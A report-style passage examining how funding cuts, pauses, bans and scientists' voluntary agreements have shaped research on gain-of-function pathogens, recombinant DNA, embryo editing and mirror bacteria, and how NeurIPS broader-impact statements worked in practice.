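Scientists in fields that nobody had singled out also found it harder to start new work. In 2025 the NIH began paying for more grants in full at the outset, so a similar budget covered fewer grants. The success rate for research applications fell from 19 to 13 per cent, partly because more people applied. *Critical Shortfall in NIH Support for Medical Physics Research* reports that total funding for medical physics barely changed, but new and competitively renewed awards fell by 51 per cent. Such a change mostly keeps people from entering a field, and it would take years to show up in a count of active projects.

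### Quick to shrink, slow to return

American stem cell research fell to about half its expected level within a year and took roughly six years to catch up, even though eager donors, sympathetic states and partners abroad made it unusually well placed to recover. When government money for speech recognition stopped in the 1970s, companies such as IBM kept the field's specialists employed, but there is no obvious industry to employ researchers who study health disparities.

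New money can also act quickly, as it did in biodefence after 2001, but funders could then recruit from a large supply of microbiologists who already had most of the skills. A cut disperses the scientists closest to a topic, who would be the most likely to apply for new funding in it. When the money returns, the funder has to recruit from more distant fields, which costs more, or train newcomers, which takes years. Those newcomers will also know that the funder has withdrawn before.

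## Pausing and banning a line of work: gain-of-function research

When the United States limited federal money for stem cell research, states and donors paid for much of the work instead. A government has more reason to worry about this when it thinks an experiment could start a pandemic, because it wants nobody to do the experiment. The main example is gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Nearly all of it is harmless. The dispute is about the small part in which scientists make a pathogen deadlier or better at spreading, usually to learn what natural strains might become. Since 2012, scientists and US administrations have tried to restrain this part with a voluntary halt, a pause in funding, several sets of review rules and finally a ban.

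### From a voluntary halt to a funding pause

In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed about half the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread between people. The NIH had helped fund both projects.

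In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days so that governments and scientists could discuss them. The halt lasted a year. As Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the US government published new rules for risky research in February 2013, a month after the halt ended. The halt delayed the experiments but didn't redirect the researchers, since both groups later went back to the same questions.

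In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories that year, the government stopped funding experiments that it could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them, by the respiratory route. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* reports that the pause applied to every federal agency, so that no agency could pay for what another had refused. The head of an agency could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

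The pause affected few projects. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, said in December 2017 that it had stopped 21 projects and that the NIH had since let ten of them continue, five on influenza and five on MERS. The other eleven went without permission for the full three years.

Meanwhile the government commissioned an assessment of the risks and benefits. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis from the time of the pause, lists the dangers that an advisory board wanted the assessment to cover, including accidents, theft and the use of published results by terrorists. The board also worried that more laboratories might take up the work, some with lower safety standards.

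### Review instead of a pause

The pause ended in December 2017, when the NIH began to use a new review framework. The framework covered experiments that would make a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent, if that pathogen was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. The NIH had to send proposals for such experiments to a panel in its parent department, Health and Human Services, and the panel weighed the risks against the benefits.

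Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, writes that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. This could mean that hardly anyone was proposing dangerous work, or that the NIH was not referring it to the panel. Critics believe the second explanation. Their main example is a set of NIH-funded experiments on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which continued during the pause and never reached the panel afterwards. NIH officials maintained that the experiments did not meet the definition. Because the NIH both funded the research and decided whether the rules covered it, outsiders had no good way to settle the dispute.

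In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (University of Nebraska Medical Center, 2024) says it covered more experiments than the old rules but fewer than a proposal that had alarmed many scientists the year before. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave it an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He thought it was much clearer than the earlier guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects. Under the policy, the NIH and other funders would still decide which proposals needed the stricter review. Britschgi reports that the second Trump administration suspended the policy before it took effect.

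### The order of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order reused a list of seven outcomes that officials had first used in 2012, but extended it from 15 pathogens and toxins to any pathogen or toxin, provided that the research could have significant consequences for society. In June the NIH responded by ending support for such research in "countries of concern", such as China, and suspending it elsewhere until a permanent policy was ready.

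In July the NIH suspended 40 projects, and both sides of the dispute objected to the list. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among the suspensions. Tuberculosis kills more people than any other infectious agent, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can cure it, so scientists don't usually consider it a pandemic threat. Most of the suspended studies were meant to find the genes that let the bacterium resist drugs or evade the immune system. NIH reviewers had judged nearly a dozen of the tuberculosis studies safe, but the agency's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, overruled them. He flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

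Hardly any of the 40 projects involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who has campaigned against gain-of-function research for years, told Britschgi that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the definition. He accused the NIH officials responsible for virology of not reporting them. This is one critic's account, and the NIH denied resisting the order. But if Ebright and Treatment Action Group are both right, the suspensions mostly missed the experiments that had prompted them and stopped work on a disease that had not been part of the debate.

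The White House missed its 2 September 2025 deadline for producing a permanent policy by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who briefly advised the NIH on the drafts, said the arguments he heard were mostly about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds.

### The ban of July 2026

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bears the date 20 July, though the White House released it on the 28th. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH's director, called it the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban covers federally funded work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these outcomes, if the result could do serious harm to society:

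- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable or more transmissible
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, which scientists had already begun to discourage among themselves.

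The policy also covers "potential" dangerous research, meaning experiments that could lead to one of the seven outcomes. These need approval from a new review body that serves all the funding agencies. Bhattacharya wrote that agencies would no longer be able to grade their own homework, which addresses the main complaint about the 2017 framework. But the review body can recommend a project only if it concludes that the work is not dangerous gain-of-function research. It cannot approve a dangerous experiment on the grounds that the benefits are large.

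Before applying for funding, scientists must state in writing whether their project falls into either category. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. Research required by a declared emergency or national security can get a faster review, of 30 days or less. The ban does not cover purely computational work, including using software to design new biological agents, but the rules apply if a project goes on to make such an agent in the laboratory.

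It is unclear whether the policy took practical effect on schedule. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November 2026 as the implementation date, because agencies had 120 days to issue guidance. That period ended on 17 November if counted from the date on the policy, or on 25 November if counted from its release. Another passage of the policy allows agencies 180 days, until January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of changes to research rules, includes an NIH notice of 16 November but still had the policy on its watchlist and advised readers to watch for agency guidance. The NIH does not appear to have published that guidance since.

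The pause therefore continues for the scientists concerned. In July the agency announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that flagged projects would stay suspended until its own rules were in place. According to a report in *Science*, which the Chinese site Huxiu republished in translation as *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the NIH had suspended at least several more studies since the original 40. Some of the suspensions puzzled scientists because the projects studied the antibodies people make against deadly viruses and did not use any pathogen directly.

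The NIH has also restricted related research. In October it revived a network for studying emerging diseases but barred it from searching for new viruses in wildlife, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Researchers said the restriction conflicted with the network's purpose.

### Defining what to prohibit

A ban needs a description that lets scientists know beforehand whether an experiment is allowed. "Gain of function" is a bad description because geneticists use it for any mutation that gives a gene a new or stronger effect, including many that cause cancer. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* points out that even growing cells in a dish gives them a chance to mutate and gain some function.

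Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, measured how little of this work is dangerous. They searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, for the phrase in titles and abstracts, used software to set aside papers on human genetics, and then read through the rest:

| Group of papers | Number |
|---|---:|
| Use the phrase "gain of function" | 20,099 |
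| Of these, concern mostly human mutations and mention no microbe | 14,750 |
| Appear to concern dangerous research | 145 |
| Of those 145, report experiments and are not reviews or commentary | 86 |
| Of those 86, meet the official criteria in the judgement of Godbold and colleagues | 15 |

Fewer than one paper in a thousand was therefore dangerous by this standard. An official who searched for the phrase would also have missed relevant papers. Godbold and colleagues knew of 62 in which scientists had transferred a gene from one microbe to another and given the second a new ability connected with disease, but only 12 of them used the phrase in the title or abstract.

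The count of 15 also depends on how strictly one reads the criteria. Godbold and colleagues left out 47 of the 86 experimental papers that were about drug resistance, mostly because the researchers were studying resistance that had already arisen in natural strains. Including them would roughly quadruple the total. The NIH seems to have read the criteria more broadly, since Treatment Action Group found that 12 of the suspended tuberculosis awards had come under the heading of resistance to treatment.

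Experts can disagree about whether research is dangerous even when they have read the finished paper. In the same study, three biodefence specialists, each with more than 15 years of experience, assessed 22 papers on viruses. *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), a summary by a scientist who has worked with several of the study's team, reports that the specialists agreed that nine were dangerous and six were not, and split on the other seven. An applicant has a harder task, because they must judge an experiment that has not happened yet.

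CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looked at methods instead of the phrase "gain of function". It found about 7,000 papers from 2000 to mid-2022 in which researchers had added functions to pathogens or removed them. About a quarter of the papers concerned vaccine development. Removing a function (loss of function) weakens a pathogen and is much less risky than adding one. But the two kinds of work often occur in the same study and use the same procedures, so a rule against one tends to restrict the other. A change that researchers expect to weaken a virus may also turn out to strengthen it.

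A regulator can avoid some of this by naming particular pathogens, as the 2012 rules did, because everyone can tell whether a laboratory works with a listed virus. But a list leaves out whatever the regulator didn't think of. Of the 15 papers that met the criteria, 12 involved bacteria or viruses, none of which was on the government's list of especially dangerous agents. The 2026 policy replaced lists with a judgement about consequences, which closes that gap but makes it much harder to tell which research is covered. Lipsitch, who wants tighter rules, said the ways of implementing it "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

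The 2014 pause was a reasonable compromise in this respect. It named three kinds of virus, two properties and one route of transmission. Officials still had to judge what an experiment was likely to produce, but only for a few projects.

### The case for the research and the case against it

Virologists argue that broad restrictions frighten people away from safe and useful work. In *Virology under the Microscope*, a group of them wrote that the vast majority of virology experiments could not increase a pathogen's potential to cause a pandemic, and that strict oversight already applied to the rare ones that could. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks that the 2026 policy is meant to chill all research on infectious disease. The penalties make this plausible, since a scientist who studies how tuberculosis survives antibiotics gains little by working close to the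 policy's unclear limits and could lose five years of funding by misjudging them.

Defenders of the policy can reply that an uncertain scientist need not guess, because the review body decides such cases and should do so within 90 days. They can also point out that the earlier oversight was strict mainly in its written rules, as the panel's handful of reviews suggests. The first reply will be much stronger if the review body works quickly and publishes clear decisions. Until then, researchers have only the suspensions of 2025 as a guide, which would lead a cautious person to avoid the subject.

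The virologists also argue that the research prepares the world for pandemics. If scientists know which mutations let an animal virus spread between people, they can watch for them in nature and start on vaccines earlier. Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale (2023), in *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments*, add that gain-of-function experiments can establish causes. Such experiments helped to show that DNA is the genetic material and that certain genes drive cancer, and cells with an added function now make insulin. These are good reasons not to ban gain-of-function methods in general, but they do little to justify the disputed experiments, since making insulin did not require a more transmissible virus.

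The benefit of the disputed experiments is harder to judge. Godbold and colleagues write that no one can currently tell from a new virus's genome whether it could cause a human pandemic. A virologist may take this as a reason for more experiments, while a critic may answer that watching for mutations has little value if we still can't interpret them after years of this research.

The critics' main argument is that even a large benefit would not be worth the worst outcome. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used records of laboratory infections to estimate the danger of working with a virulent, transmissible influenza virus. They put the chance of starting a pandemic at between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent for each laboratory in each year. Suppose that such a pandemic would kill ten million people, which is an invented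 but not an extreme figure. At the lower estimate, the expected cost is

0.0001 × 10,000,000 = 1,000 deaths per laboratory per year

Few experiments could justify that. Fouchier replied in 2015 with an estimate for his own laboratory that took its specific precautions into account. He concluded that an accident of this kind would happen less than once in 33 billion years. Assuming the same ten million deaths per accident, the expected toll is about 0.0003 deaths a year.

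The two estimates differ by a factor of more than three million, so the disagreement about risk matters far more than small differences in judgement about benefits. Fouchier was right that general accident records may not describe an unusually careful laboratory. But accepting his figure requires great confidence that the precautions will work as intended and that nobody has overlooked a way for them to fail together. Someone who gave Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being correct would still expect ten deaths per laboratory per year. Unless the benefit is unusually clear, that is a strong argument for stopping experiments meant to make a likely pandemic virus more transmissible, though it has almost no bearing on tuberculosis research or antibody studies.

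COVID-19 has not resolved the dispute. In *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2020) thought the pandemic supported some arguments of both camps. It showed how much damage a new virus can do, which is a reason to study such viruses and also a reason not to make them. Scientists still disagree about whether the pandemic began in a laboratory or with an infected animal.

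### What the restrictions did to the amount of research

No published study seems to measure how the 2014 pause, or any of the other steps, changed the amount of gain-of-function research. An economist could adapt the method Furman and colleagues used for stem cells, comparing American papers on influenza, SARS and MERS with papers from other countries and with American papers on viruses the pause did not cover.

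The result would probably be inconclusive, because the pause was small. CSET's 7,000 papers amount to about 310 a year. If each of the eleven projects that stayed stopped would have produced one such paper a year, the pause removed about 3.5 per cent of the annual total, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary yearly variation. The analyst would also have to decide which papers to count, and even specialists disagree about that. It might be better to record what the 21 laboratories worked on before, during and after the pause.

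The number of reviews under the 2017 framework can't replace such a study. A low number could mean that the rules discouraged scientists from proposing dangerous experiments, which would be a success of a kind. It could equally mean that scientists went on as before and described their work in a way that didn't trigger review.

It is also unknown how many people left. The best indication comes from Tham and colleagues' study of interrupted NIH grants, which found that even short gaps drove some junior researchers out of American employment. The 2014 pause lasted 38 months, and the July 2025 suspensions have lasted about 17 so far. Some people have presumably moved to other work, particularly from laboratories with only one grant. But a suspended project is often only part of a laboratory's work, so many could have stayed and changed topic. Treatment Action Group warned in 2025 that the tuberculosis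 suspensions threatened jobs in ten states, but gave no count of actual losses. Godbold and colleagues think scientists are probably hesitating to submit proposals on how pathogens spread and cause disease, but this is an informed guess.

American restrictions have limited reach abroad. About half of the papers that CSET found had no contributors with American affiliations. When the signatories of the voluntary halt declared in January 2013 that research could resume in countries that had settled their rules, anyone with American funding still had to wait. Moving such work is technically easy in many cases, since about a fifth of the papers used an old laboratory technique that needs no gene-editing tools. Nobody seems to have counted how many projects, if any, have moved abroad to escape the American rules. The 2026 policy forbids federal support for life sciences research in countries of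 concern, but it can't stop those countries from funding their own.

Private donors are probably less likely to replace government funding for gain-of-function research than they were for stem cell research. Patients and donors badly wanted stem cell treatments, but few philanthropists would want to be associated with making a virus more dangerous. Universities can still use their own funds. In 2022, Boston University said it had not needed the NIH's approval for a disputed experiment on the COVID-19 virus because it had paid for the experiment itself.

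Under the 2026 policy, a university that takes any federal money for life sciences must look for privately funded work of this kind and report it every year. Nearly every large American university takes such money, so the threat of losing it gives the government influence over research it doesn't fund. A company that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and is warned that not doing so may affect its chances of getting federal funding later. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping this research everywhere in the United States would require a new law.

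## Restraint agreed among scientists: recombinant DNA, germline editing and mirror bacteria

The influenza researchers who halted their bird flu experiments in 2012 acted without a government order. Biologists have agreed to hold back in at least three other cases: recombinant DNA in the 1970s, inherited changes to human genes since 2015, and mirror bacteria since 2024. Such agreements cost little and can cross borders more easily than one country's funding rules. But the scientists who make them usually can't inspect laboratories or punish violations, so the agreements depend on others' willingness to comply.

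### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was working with DNA from a monkey tumour virus. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where Berg lectured on this work and about eighty people then argued until midnight about the hazards.

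Three years later, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria a type of antibiotic resistance new to their species. The other was linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. Scientists could still link ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, though the letter warned them not to do so lightly. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen also decided to sign. They had pioneered gene cloning, so the limit they asked others to accept would also apply to them.

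The letter set no penalty, and nobody monitored compliance. But a scientist who ignored it would have gained little without publishing the result, and colleagues in the field had all read the letter. No breach of the halt is known. The halt was also fairly easy to observe, because few laboratories had mastered the technique, most other gene cloning could continue, and it lasted only about seven months.

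The pause ended at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, when scientists from several countries agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The rules matched precautions to risk, using more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside them. People often recall the meeting as a model of scientists governing themselves, but in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), the historian Luis Campos calls it "incredibly messy and human" and says participants didn't start setting guidelines until lawyers brought up liability. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now complained that his colleagues were delaying research because of dangers nobody could measure. He later said he would rather eat grams of the altered bacteria than be licked by a neighbour's dog, according to *The Doomsday Organism*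 (Zadeh, 2026).

In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations and made them a condition of its grants, so the restraint was purely voluntary for less than two years. In 1977 a journalist at *Science* revealed that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing other groups to clone the insulin gene, had used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. They had destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, and they had to explain themselves at a Senate hearing.

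The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. Tests had shown that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the gut and that cloned virus DNA was much less infectious than people had feared. Industry was also pressing for change. Boyer had co-founded Genentech in 1976, and human insulin made by bacteria went on sale in 1982. The new evidence and the commercial pressure both favored looser rules, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The halt allowed time to write rules and did not turn researchers away from the subject.

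### Editing human embryos

A change to the genes of an egg, sperm or early embryo (the germline) can pass to later generations. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made such changes much easier in the 2010s. In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington, chaired by David Baltimore, another signatory of the 1974 letter. The organisers said that laboratory research on embryos could continue, but that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was acceptable.

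This drew a clear line, since everyone can tell whether a pregnancy has begun, but the conditions for crossing it were much vaguer. *Trust in Science*, which compares the germline ban with Asilomar, explains that the central concern in 1975 was uncertainty about how recombinant DNA and the organisms carrying it would behave. Experiments could reduce that uncertainty, but they can't establish whether society agrees, and the summit named nobody to decide. In 2017 a committee of the American academies added to the confusion by concluding that trials might be permissible for serious diseases under strict oversight.

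In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed in 2019. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans, and some had tried to talk him out of them, but none had warned about them publicly. The news broke when a reporter found the trial in a Chinese registry. The scientists' knowledge of the plans did not prevent the births, which shows a serious weakness in any norm that relies on colleagues to notice breaches.

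A Chinese court convicted He of practising medicine illegally and sent him to prison for three years, and two of his colleagues received lighter sentences. China later made implanting edited embryos itself a crime. Scientists themselves could threaten only disgrace, and that was unlikely to deter He, who, according to Zadeh, believed the work would win him a Nobel Prize.

The norm strengthened after the scandal, at least for a time. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced in 2019 that he wanted to produce edited babies too, scientists and the health ministry opposed him, and he did not go ahead. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. Their members treat people who have already been born, so a ban would restrict little of their work, and a second scandal could damage their whole industry.

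Other companies now want to loosen the limits on embryo editing. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York start-up founded by Cathy Tie that hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Another American company, Preventive, announced about $30 million in funding in 2025. The technique is also improving. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, June 2026) reported that scientists had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. They used base editing, which changes individual letters of DNA and often works better than earlier CRISPR methods, according to *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (The Irish Times, 2026).

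This kind of research doesn't breach the 2015 norm, which always allowed work on embryos in the laboratory. But it could eventually satisfy the norm's safety condition, leaving only the requirement for social agreement, which a company could claim to have met because nobody knows how to measure it. United States law is a firmer obstacle, because since the end of 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

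### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Life uses almost entirely one form of each. Its DNA is right-handed, and the amino acids in its proteins are left-handed. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody can make one yet, and most estimates put that ability 10 to 30 years away.

In 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and creating mirror bacteria was a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Ornes. The foundation awarded about $4 million to a team that included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota. Glass recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended the meeting.

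In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, started paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological dangers, including mirror bacteria. In 2022 Esvelt took his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, and none of them could reassure him. Adamala joined the group examining the problem and gave up her own plan to build a mirror cell. The norm therefore began only partly with researchers, since a funder had paid one of them to look for the danger.

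In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) concluded that mirror bacteria might spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to reversed ones. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, which could live on nutrients that have no handedness. The 38 scientists wrote that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

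They wanted to stop any research aimed at making a mirror bacterium, and the production of a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They asked for no new restrictions on individual mirror molecules, which may make long-lasting drugs because the body's enzymes can't easily break them down. Most research on building ordinary cells from scratch could also continue.

The warning changed research plans unusually quickly. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that earlier projects have been "scaled back or abandoned", and that the warning's co-authors do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for measures to prevent their creation. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe, and Renaissance Philanthropy published a similar refusal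 in November 2025. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's main public funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

Filippa Lentzos, who studies biosecurity at King's College London, told Zadeh that a real halt needs "something with teeth", and that funders and academic publishers are best placed to supply it. The American ban of July 2026 partly meets that need, since it covers mirror organisms. Detecting a breach is harder. Adamala and colleagues suggested monitoring purchases of the mirror-image building blocks of DNA, which could reveal a project early. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) describes a possible way to detect mirror life itself, but that would help only after someone had made it.

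The hardest dispute is over the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that build proteins, and a mirror version could produce mirror drugs more efficiently than chemists can. It would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Adamala thinks scientists should stop there, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some others also see it as a red line. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, who has spent a decade trying to build one, argues that an enormous gap separates it from a living organism. Nearly everyone accepts the norm against making mirror cells, which nobody seems to be attempting, but scientists still disagree about extending it to mirror ribosomes, which would end a working laboratory's project.

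Some scientists also doubt the danger. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas expects mirror bacteria to struggle because most food has the wrong handedness for them and natural microbes would compete for the rest. Others point out that the immune system recognises some sugars in both mirror-image forms. Early computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but the evidence on immunity is weaker. Researchers could test the immune response by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, without building a mirror organism. If the results were reassuring, the norm might loosen as the recombinant DNA rules did.

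### Five conditions for restraint to hold

The three cases suggest that restraint is more likely to hold when few groups can do the work, it is clear which work is off limits, there is little money to be made from it, other methods offer much the same benefits, and funders or the law back the agreement.

| | Recombinant DNA | Germline editing | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups able to do the work | Few in 1974, many soon after | Many | None yet |
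| Clarity of the line | Clear during the halt | Clear (no pregnancy) | Clear for the organism, disputed for the ribosome |
| Commercial value | Large | Small so far, perhaps large later | Little foreseen |
| Substitutes | Few | Embryo screening, for most couples | Chemical synthesis of mirror molecules |
| Backing by funders or law | NIH rules from 1976 | Legal bans in many countries | Some funders' refusals, US policy of 2026 |
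| Outcome | Halt held, then gave way to safety rules | One scientist known to have broken it | No serious test yet |

This is a hypothesis drawn from only three cases, too few to show which of the five conditions matters most or whether all five matter. The conditions are also not independent. For example, commercial value attracts more groups, and funders find it easier to refuse money for something with a good substitute. Someone who chose different cases might have drawn up a different list.

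A more sceptical reading is that these norms held only where few people wanted to do the work, so the agreements mostly reflected a lack of interest. Hardly any doctors wanted to edit embryos in 2015, when the technique was unsafe and most couples at risk of passing on a disease could have their embryos screened instead. Mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and had no customers. Recombinant DNA was the only one of the three that many scientists badly wanted to use, and the halt on it lasted seven months.

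The mirror bacteria case doesn't fit the sceptics' account well, though they are right about a good deal. In 2019 researchers wanted to make the bacteria and had won grants to start. They changed their minds because colleagues from other disciplines persuaded them of a danger they had overlooked, so the campaign was partly responsible for the lack of interest. Giving up was easy, though, because the goal was distant and they could use their skills on ordinary synthetic cells. The 1974 halt is also a partial exception, because scientists kept to it despite being eager to do the work. It shows that people may accept a short, narrow delay in work they want to do if they expect to resume it soon.

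Germline editing will probably be the best test of these explanations, because conditions have become less favourable to its norm since 2015. The technique is getting safer, and some companies now have a financial reason to want the norm relaxed. If they comply for another decade because they have no legal alternative, legal backing will look more important than a lack of demand. If they instead find a country that allows the work and customers follow them, the sceptics will have the better case.

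## What conferences, journals and prizes can change

Filippa Lentzos hoped that academic publishers, as well as funders, would help enforce the norm against mirror bacteria. Researchers need publications to get jobs and grants, so the people who run journals and conferences have power over them. They can require something of every paper, such as a discussion of its risks. They can also reward some papers by accepting them, creating a special track for them or giving them a prize. A requirement applies to everyone who submits, but authors may be able to meet it by adding a paragraph. Rewards can influence many more people than receive them, because others may change what they do in the hope of winning one or because a reward has made a topic look promising.

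The most important venues in AI are conferences. The three largest for machine learning are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and a paper at any of them counts heavily when a young researcher looks for a job.

### The NeurIPS impact statement

In 2018 a group of computer scientists proposed that peer reviewers should expect authors to discuss both the harmful and the good effects of their work. NeurIPS tried the idea in 2020 by requiring each of its more than 9,000 submissions to include an impact statement covering possible positive and negative consequences for society.

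The organisers made the broader impact requirement easy to satisfy. The statement did not count towards the page limit, researchers submitting very theoretical work could write that it was not applicable, and a poor statement alone would not get a paper rejected. Separately, reviewers could flag a paper that raised ethical concerns. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, report that the organisers sent 13 flagged papers with good technical reviews to a group of ethics advisers. The organisers rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed a problematic dataset.

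Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About 10 per cent of the papers effectively opted out, some with just the words "Not applicable". The average statement was 169 words long, about one short paragraph. Engagement depended mostly on how close the research was to practical use:

| Main subject of the paper | Opted out | Average length in words |
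|---|---:|---:|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

The opt-out rate varied less by employer. It was 11 per cent for papers written only by academics, 9 per cent for collaborations between universities and companies, and 7 per cent for papers written only by company researchers, although the last figure comes from only eight papers. Statements by all-American teams averaged 182 words, compared with 135 for all-Chinese teams. Ashurst and colleagues suggest different attitudes to ethics as one reason, but writing in a second language could explain the gap just as well.

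Ashurst and colleagues tested whether authors were willing to name harms by counting synonyms. An average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and 1.3 of "strength" but only 0.6 of "limitation". They acknowledge that this measure is crude. It misses the mention of a use in healthcare, for example, which the author probably means as a benefit. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) found the same tendency in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, for which they read 300 of the statements and sorted them by theme. Some authors left out negative effects, mentioned them only briefly or said there were none, and some discussed only the effects on their own technical field. The most common concerns were bias (24 per cent of statements), robustness and reliability (21 per cent) and privacy (19 per cent). Only 6 per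 cent discussed effects on jobs.

The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. So the new rule may have led to some real research on risks, although OpenAI might have done it anyway. The paper won one of the conference's best paper awards and encouraged many other groups to build larger language models. Its effect on what people studied almost certainly came from its results much more than from its statement.

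Most authors put in far less effort. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, about three quarters of whom had submitted a paper. The vast majority had spent less than two hours on their broader impact statement. More than 75 per cent of those who submitted believed that reviewers had ignored it, and almost 90 per cent thought it unclear how reviewers would judge it. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one respondent wrote. Others said that the exercise had made them think about the effects of their work. The sample was small, and because the survey reached people through social media and mailing lists, it may have attracted researchers with strong opinions.

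### The checklist and the ethics reviewers

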